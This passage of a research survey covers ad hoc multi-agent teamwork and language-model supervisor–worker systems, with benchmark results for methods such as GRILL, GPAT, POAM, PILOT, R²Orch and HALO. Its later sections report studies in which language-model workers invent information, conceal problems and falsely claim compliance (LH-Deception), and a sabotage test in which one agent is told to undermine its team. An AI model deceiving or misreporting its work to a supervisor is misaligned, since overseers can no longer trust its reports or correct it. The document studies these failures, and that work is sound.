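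In the foraging task, GRILL earned clearly higher returns than all three alternatives, whether the agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. More than 90 per cent of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. In the reaching task, all the methods did about equally well when the goals overlapped. They all did considerably worse when the goals did not overlap, because they kept going to corners where the teammate would never join them.

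Even in the foraging task, GRILL missed opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods did. The 90 per cent figure does not reflect this, because any fruit that the agent values and can pick alone counts as worthwhile. An agent that never helped with heavy fruit could still score 100 per cent by picking only light fruit. Such caution can lose a lot of reward. In the reaching task, for example, meeting at a corner gives five times the reward of going to the centre, so it is the better choice whenever the teammate has more than a 20 per cent chance of coming.

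A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's next action and uses the resulting summary to choose goals. In the foraging task, its benefit depended on how much the cue revealed:

| Cue about the teammate's goals | Increase in average return over GRILL |
|---|---|
| Clear (noise variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Noisy (variance 1) | 95.2% |
| Absent | 142.6% |

A model of the teammate adds little if the agent can already see what the teammate wants. With a variance of 1, the noise in the cue is typically as large as the difference between a goal the teammate values and one it does not, so the teammate's behaviour becomes a much better guide to what it wants. But the percentages probably exaggerate GRILL-M's resilience, because GRILL's own return presumably falls as the cue gets worse. They show that GRILL-M loses less, although not how well it performs without the cue.

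In both tasks, the agent could see the whole grid and was tested with only one teammate at a time. GRILL also needs recordings of other agents pursuing the same goals, and these experiments used two million time steps of them. A supervisor could collect such data in a busy warehouse, but perhaps not on the first day with a new kind of robot.

### Teammates trained for another task

GRILL's teammates pursue their own goals competently. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, allows for teammates that may be poor at the team's task because they trained for something else or with other partners. The paper, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, defines an ad hoc multi-agent Markov decision process as

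$$M=\langle S,N,\mathsf{a},\{A_i\},p,r,\{\pi_i\},\gamma\rangle$$

S is the set of states, N is the set of agents, and $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent i. p gives the probabilities of moving between states, r is the team's reward, and γ is the discount factor. Agent a is the learner. Each teammate i follows a fixed policy $\pi_i$ that the learner doesn't know.

A teammate's aims affect the learner only through its actions. Because the teammate's policy never changes, the learner can treat the teammate as part of the environment, which reduces the problem to a single-agent Markov decision process. However, each new team creates a different environment, and the learner may have no time to train in it.

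Nigam's method, GPAT, prepares by training one policy with each of several practice teams and keeping them in a library. With a new team, the learner considers every action in its current state and picks the one that any policy in the library rates highest:

$$\pi^{\mathsf{a}}(s)\in\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{i}\;Q_i(s,a)$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ according to library policy $i$. The learner can use one policy to fetch an item and another to deliver it, without deciding which practice team its new teammates most resemble.

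This technique, generalised policy improvement, normally guarantees a result at least as good as any single policy in the library. The guarantee applies when only the reward changes, but new teammates change the environment instead. An estimate of a policy's value made with a strong partner may be far too high when the partner is weak.

To reduce this problem, GPAT counts only what the learner's own actions contribute to the team's reward. Suppose one policy, trained with an excellent fruit picker, learned that going to the orchard was worth 10 to the team, but the learner contributed only 1 of that. Another policy, trained with a weak partner, learned that going to the field was worth 6, of which the learner contributed 5. The learner would choose the orchard if it compared team rewards, even though the excellent picker may not be there this time. Comparing its own contributions leads it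 to choose the field instead.

Nigam reports testing GPAT in foraging, a predator-and-prey game and the cooking game Overcooked, and demonstrating it with small wheeled robots. GPAT coordinated well with new teams if its library contained some relevant skills, but could struggle if it did not. In Overcooked it did significantly better than the alternatives, though every method fell further short of an ideal policy than in the other tests. The three-page paper gives no figures for these results. Nigam next plans to let the learner infer new teammates' behaviour while working with them, which would help when the library has no relevant skills.

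### Several controlled agents among strangers

An organisation may control several of the agents in a team. Wang and colleagues call this N-agent ad hoc teamwork. The organisation controls N of the team's M members, and the number and identity of the others can change from one task to the next. For example, a company's warehouse robots may have to lift a box with whichever of another company's robots are nearby.

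Training one adaptable agent and copying it is not enough, because the copies may need different roles. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. An agent outside the organisation's control chooses 1 a third of the time.

With only one controlled agent, the team wins 4/9 of the time whatever that agent does, so training gives it no reason to prefer either number. If two identical copies each choose at random, the team still wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which happens 2/3 of the time.

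POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling) trains the controlled agents together. Each controlled agent has a network that summarises the agent's past observations and actions. The network learns by predicting what the agent's teammates observe and do. The agent's policy uses the summary to adapt to its teammates as it learns more about them. The critic learns from every agent's experience, but the policy learns only from the controlled agents' experience.

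Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a game where three predators chase a prey, and in four StarCraft battles. The unfamiliar teammates came from the pool described earlier, built with five algorithms. Over three runs per task, POAM finished with a higher return than the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the other two, it learned faster than a version without the teammate model but reached about the same final return.

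The researchers then tested POAM with teammates it had not encountered in training. It did significantly better than the version without a teammate model in the same three tasks and slightly better in the other two. The new teammates came from the same five algorithms with different random seeds, so this was a fairly mild test. Wang and colleagues had also left out several tasks in which mixing teams made little difference, so the results do not show how often a teammate model is useful.

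Training POAM requires the uncontrolled agents' observations as well as their actions, but a rival company might not share its robots' camera images. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) avoids this requirement by giving its encoder only the controlled agents' observations and actions. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) considers two critics, one that receives the uncontrolled agents' histories and one that averages over what those histories might have been.

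In POAM, the controlled agents are all of one type and cannot communicate, and all agents share one reward. Nobody has combined POAM with GRILL's ability to recognise teammates that have different objectives, although a fleet of robots working among other companies' robots would probably need both.

### Hostile teammates

The field assumes that teammates will cooperate, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still listed this as a key assumption. A teammate that wants the team to fail violates it. Fujimoto and colleagues list challenges and research directions but offer no tested defence. Simple calculations show what detection, robust policies and exclusion could achieve.

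A supervisor can easily detect a saboteur only if the saboteur is careless. Suppose 5 per cent of workers are saboteurs, and an honest worker fails 40 per cent of its tasks. If saboteurs always fail, a worker that fails five tasks in a row has an 84 per cent chance of being a saboteur. If saboteurs fail only half the time, the supervisor needs roughly 300 tasks to be 95 per cent sure. Even then, the supervisor could not tell a saboteur from an honest worker that happened to fail half the time.

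A leader can get evidence faster by testing how the teammate reacts. In the first game, a best-responding teammate with a one-round memory moves to column 3 as soon as it sees the leader play row 3. If it stays on column 1, it may have a longer memory, be acting at random or be hostile, and a few more rounds will help the leader tell which. However, a patient saboteur could pass the test by following the leader to the best cell and leaving later, when that would do more damage.

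*Robust policies* limit losses without identifying their cause. In the same game, the leader can guarantee 10 per round by staying in row 2. It can guarantee an average of about 14.9 by choosing rows 1, 2 and 3 at random, with probabilities of 56, 9 and 35 per cent. But this mixture earns the same average whatever the teammate does, even with a friendly teammate that the leader could have led to an outcome worth 40. This much caution makes sense only if the teammate is likely to be hostile or a single failure would be disastrous.

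*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports the closest experiment on robustness, in which teams of language-model agents discussed how to rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the Moon or at sea. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Performance barely fell, regardless of team size. The researchers suggest that discussion diluted the saboteur's contribution, just as it diluted experts' good advice in their other tests.

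That protection depends on the group being able to ignore a bad suggestion, but a robot that blocks a doorway or drops its end of a box does damage without persuading anyone. The study also tested only one saboteur at a time, and its teams did not have to identify or remove that member.

A leader may not have the authority to exclude a suspect teammate, but it can stop relying on that teammate, as GRILL's agent should when no goals overlap, and work on whatever it can finish alone. This helps only if the suspect teammate cannot interfere with that work. GRILL's teammates never tried to interfere because they only pursued their own fruit.

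A supervisor that can remove workers has to consider how many honest ones it will lose. Suppose again that 5 per cent are hostile, and that a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest workers. Almost half of the flagged workers will be honest. Removing everyone flagged may be acceptable if others can do the same jobs, but not if one of them is the only worker able to open the loading-bay door.

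## Language-model supervisors and workers

A supervisor of language-model agents assigns goals in ordinary language. It splits a job into tasks, writes each worker a brief, reads the result, and decides whether to accept it, correct it or try another worker. Each worker is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the output and chooses its next step. The model is often another company's product, so the supervisor cannot retrain it. But the supervisor can write almost any instruction, and the worker will usually attempt it.

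### Correcting a worker during a task

In many of these systems, the supervisor hears nothing until the worker has finished, by which time an early mistake may have ruined the run. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, describe PILOT, a supervisor that stays in contact throughout:

1. The supervisor starts one or more workers. Each has its own task and its own context, which is the text the model has in view.
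2. A worker can report progress or a risk and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer.
3. If the supervisor suspects a problem, it reads the relevant part of the worker's log. It can send a correction, which reaches the worker at its next turn, or stop the run.
4. The supervisor automatically receives final results, errors and alerts about inactive workers.
5. It saves useful procedures and known pitfalls in a library that later workers load.

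In one run, a worker had to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The worker spent over 20 minutes adjusting its own designs, but they kept tying their matches. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test that against the actual opponents. The worker adapted one, which won often enough to pass.

Xiao and colleagues tested PILOT on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with the same frozen model as supervisor and worker. PILOT completed an average of 71.6 per cent of tasks across two models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, compared with 66.3 per cent for Pi, the single-agent system it extends. PILOT also scored 4.4 points higher than Pi on one set of software repairs, but was level with it on another.

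Steering explains only part of the gain. The researchers read the logs and credited steering only if the supervisor had found a specific problem, the worker had followed the correction, and the corrected approach had led to success. This was true of 2.3 per cent of successful Terminal-Bench runs with GLM-5.1 and 10.6 per cent with Kimi-K2.6. With two runs per task, the GLM-5.1 success rates correspond to 128 successful runs for PILOT and 117 for Pi. Steering helped in only three of the 128, so most of the 11-run difference must come from something else, such as clearer briefs, less cluttered contexts or chance. With Kimi-K2.6, steering helped in 13 or 14 runs, but PILOT had only eight more successes than Pi. Either some of those runs would have succeeded without steering, or PILOT failed in other runs where Pi would have succeeded.

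The library had a larger effect. Over 20 further rounds on the same tasks, the best success rate with GLM-5.1 rose from 66.3 to 80.9 per cent, although the model never changed. But the agents were practising the tasks they were tested on, and the benchmark's own tests determined which library entries were kept after each round, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

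### Training a supervisor over fixed workers

PILOT's supervisor is an ordinary language model following instructions. Other researchers train the supervisor and leave the workers alone, as in AT-MARL and M³RL.

*R²Orch* (2026) trains a supervisor, called the Director, to design a team. The Director adds workers one at a time, writes their roles, chooses each one's model, and decides who passes work to whom. The frozen workers then carry out the plan. The Director's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, with a deduction for the cost of the workers. Unlike PILOT's supervisor, the Director does not redirect workers once they have started.

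Training has the Director attempt each task several times and reinforces the choices made in better-than-average attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. A second model, the Proposer, therefore looks for tasks of intermediate difficulty. If p is the Director's chance of success, the target is

$$\ell=4p(1-p)$$

which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.36 when p is 0.9, and 0 when success or failure is certain.

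The Director starts with written advice, which training removes piece by piece until none is left. For each task, training withholds a piece of advice from a random selection of the attempts and compares the success rates with and without it. If two of three attempts succeed with the advice and two of five succeed without it, the difference is 0.27, but with so few attempts it could easily be chance. Training therefore averages the differences over many tasks and removes a piece once its expected benefit is close to zero.

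It outperformed every alternative on all 12 benchmarks. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Worker alone | Director, ordinary training | Director, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 47.2 | 73.4 | 90.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 32.8 | 71.7 | 91.1 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 15.8 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 48.7 | 59.3 | 81.3 |
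| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 23.6 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the Proposer or the advice, accounted for more than half of the gain over the lone worker on ten of the 12 benchmarks. The full method's lead over the next-best system was much smaller, averaging 2.7 points on four benchmarks not used in training. The test sets were small, with 30 questions for AIME and 128 for each of the others.

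Good organisation can hardly explain the rise in the NQ-Open score from 23.6 to 83, because several copies of one model contain no more factual knowledge than a single copy. The teams may have had search tools that the lone worker lacked.

After training with one model as its worker, the Director also improved the results of six others on every benchmark, without retraining. The weaker models improved most. This ability to transfer is a considerable advantage over M³RL, which needed a great many training episodes with its workers. However, the six new models differed mainly in ability, and none had its own objectives for the Director to discover.

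Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, train a supervisor called HALO for a narrower job. Their system translates a request into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A planning program then looks for a solution and a validator checks it. If the plan fails, HALO picks one of 21 specialised workers to repair the translation or the plan. Most workers are prompted language models, but some are ordinary programs. HALO is an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs only the number of the worker to call.

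To train HALO, the researchers had GPT-5-mini act as the supervisor and kept about 200 runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded this set by rewording requests and renaming objects, then filtered the results. HALO learned to copy the choice of worker at each step. Like M³RL's performance history, this method uses past results to judge which worker suits a job. But it treats every choice in a successful run as correct, including unnecessary ones that survived the filtering.

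| | GPT-5-mini as supervisor | Gemini-3-Flash as supervisor | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Success, Natural Plan | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Cost of supervision per problem | $0.18–0.22 | $0.06–0.08 | $0.004 |

HALO outperformed the model it learned from, and Mangannavar and colleagues give two plausible reasons. It copied only successful runs, and it has three fixed rules for easy decisions, such as calling the syntax worker when there is a syntax error. These rules handle about a third of its decisions. Testing GPT-5-mini with the same rules would have shown how much of the improvement came from training. The costs in the table also exclude the workers. Separately, the researchers withheld four kinds of problem from training, and success on these was within about 5 to 8 points of the usual level.

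PILOT, the Director and HALO all assume that their workers cooperate. A worker may misunderstand its instructions or lack the necessary skill, but none of these systems allows for a worker whose own objective differs from its assigned goal.

### A manager whose workers have their own rewards

The formal model in the Manager Agent proposal from Masters and colleagues gives each worker its own reward. For example, a worker rewarded for finishing its own tasks on time may hand in a thin market report, even though the product launch depends on that report. The proposed solution is a Nash equilibrium that is also efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

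The experiments do not test this part of the proposal. Masters and colleagues built a simulator with 20 projects, such as launching an airline route or negotiating a contract. GPT-5 managed teams of AI workers and simulated people in three ways, with five runs of each project. Goals and constraints are scored from 0 to 1:

| Manager's method | Goals achieved | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|
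| Takes a random type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons about what to do at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start, using descriptions of the workers' skills, achieved more than the one that kept intervening, but it was worse at following constraints such as obtaining the required approvals. The intervening manager took an average of 46.9 simulated hours, partly because other tasks had to wait for people to finish theirs. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. In Lee and colleagues' lane-choosing game, by contrast, frequent reassignment helped, but it caused no delay there.

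GPT-5, the stronger model, achieved more goals than the older GPT-4.1 but was no better at following constraints. It split up tasks 14.5 times as often and added 26 times as many dependencies between them, while GPT-4.1 sent more messages and checked progress more often. Both models have since had successors, which may do better.

The other three measures were completion time, how well the work matched the client's preferences, and communication with the client. None of the five shows whether a worker put its own reward ahead of the project.

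### Workers that misreport their work

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a conflict between worker and supervisor. One language model works through 14 linked tasks for a start-up, from analysing the market to planning the launch. Another supervises it and allows up to three attempts at each task. After each attempt, the supervisor gives feedback and updates three scores between −1 and 1, for its trust in the worker, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort with the relationship. A task is complete when satisfaction is high enough.

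Random events put the worker under pressure. In one, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless they receive a report within two weeks, although rushed analysis would be unreliable. Other events involve missing data, conflicting goals, competition and moral dilemmas. The events span four levels of pressure.

When the tasks are over, a third model audits the whole history. It looks for invented information, concealment and evasion, and rates each deception from 0 to 4 for severity. The researchers also had people check the auditor's reliability. They tested 11 models as workers, with 20 runs of each and the same sequences of events for all:

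| Worker | Interactions judged deceptive | Average severity of deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | 2.5 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | 2.8 |

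Invented information was the most common kind of deception. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the interview round when citing documents. Gemini kept citing them incorrectly while claiming to have understood the requirement. Some deceptions came several turns after the event that prompted them, and auditing the whole history found 7.1 per cent more deceptions than checking only the step after each event.

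These rates don't measure how often the models lie deliberately. The tasks ask for confident business analysis, sometimes with data missing, and a model may invent a figure without intending to mislead. Either way, a supervisor cannot rely on the report. The models date from November 2024 to August 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Workers that deceived more received lower trust scores from the supervisor. DeepSeek V3, which had the highest deception rate, averaged below −0.75. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but the supervisor may have been reacting to poor work. Its satisfaction fell along with its trust, and a model that invents figures may also write weaker reports. To show that the supervisor detected the deception itself, the researchers would have to compare honest and deceptive reports of similar quality.

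### Stated bonuses and stable preferences

If a language-model worker has aims of its own, a supervisor might try to outweigh them with a bonus. The bonus can be a promise in the instructions, such as $100 for a working program, or a reward during training, which changes the model so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The Director in *R²Orch* receives a training reward, which works even if nobody tells the Director about it.

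Shu and Tian's trained workers were offered bonuses and received them during training, so they could learn to connect the offer with the reward. A language-model worker from another developer may never have had that chance. The supervisor can promise a bonus but cannot add it to the worker's training, so any effect depends on how the model already responds to such promises. The worker usually cannot spend the money or check that the supervisor paid it.

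A stated payment may influence a language model's decisions, as it seemed to in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. But all the contracts had the same terms, so the experiment does not show whether a larger payment would have led a model to choose a different task or work better. Workers in PILOT, HALO and the Manager Agent experiments received no offer of payment.

A supervisor could test the promise's effect with the method that *R²Orch* uses for written advice. The supervisor would include the promise in a random half of the attempts at a task and compare the results. Language-model workers suit this test because the supervisor can easily start many copies from the same point. To reliably detect an increase in success from 60 to 70 per cent, the supervisor would still need about 350 attempts with the promise and 350 without.

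Finding the smallest sufficient bonus would be harder, because the worker's preferences must stay the same from one offer to the next. In the earlier example with four offers for stone, a single inconsistent reply would have ruled out the correct answer for good. If a worker answered according to its preferences 90 per cent of the time, all four replies would be right only 66 per cent of the time. Making each offer three times and taking the majority reply would raise this to 89 per cent if the errors were independent.

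The same wording could cause a language model to make the same error every time. Xu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that context matters a great deal. GPT-4o deceived more as the pressure rose from low to high, but less when it became critical. At that level, it tended to respond to the event by telling itself to be honest and reliable. If the model had weighed honesty against the stakes, with a fixed value for each, it should have deceived most when the stakes were highest. The experiment did not test choices between tasks, so it does not rule out stable preferences between them. But a supervisor should not assume that a bonus that worked with one description of a task will work with another.

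The guarantees for steering no-regret learners do not apply to a frozen language model. It can adapt within a conversation, but if each new conversation starts without a record of its earlier losses, it can repeat the same mistakes indefinitely.

### What a worker's own account is worth

Unlike Shu and Tian's workers, language-model workers can tell the supervisor what they are good at and how the work is going. These reports are weak evidence of a worker's skill or aims, so they cannot replace observation, even though observation is slow. Barkan and colleagues' models overestimated their chances of success, and the workers in Xu and colleagues' study often misrepresented what they had done.

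Suppose a worker completes 60 per cent of its tasks and always reports its successes. If it also claims success after half of its failures, 75 per cent of its success reports are correct. If it always claims success, the supervisor learns nothing from the reports. A check that catches nine out of ten false claims would raise the 75 per cent to about 97 per cent.

Unchecked reports can also lead the supervisor to prefer the wrong worker. If one worker succeeds 70 per cent of the time and reports its failures, while another succeeds 50 per cent of the time and always reports success, a record based on their reports will favour the second. Performance histories and result-based contracts can still be useful with language models, but only if someone other than the worker checks the results.

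Checking a worker's output is easiest when a program can do it, as HALO's validator does for plans. For work without such a test, such as a market analysis, a supervisor can open the cited documents, ask a different model to repeat a sample of the work, or occasionally assign a task with a known answer. PILOT's supervisor can read a worker's log, but it may not do so if the worker reports steady progress. If the supervisor and worker are copies of the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

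The supervisor's judgement may also be unreliable. In an October 2026 benchmark, all six supervisor models tested could be led to involve a worker outside its assigned scope. Restrictions on each worker's access should therefore not depend on the supervisor always giving the right instructions.
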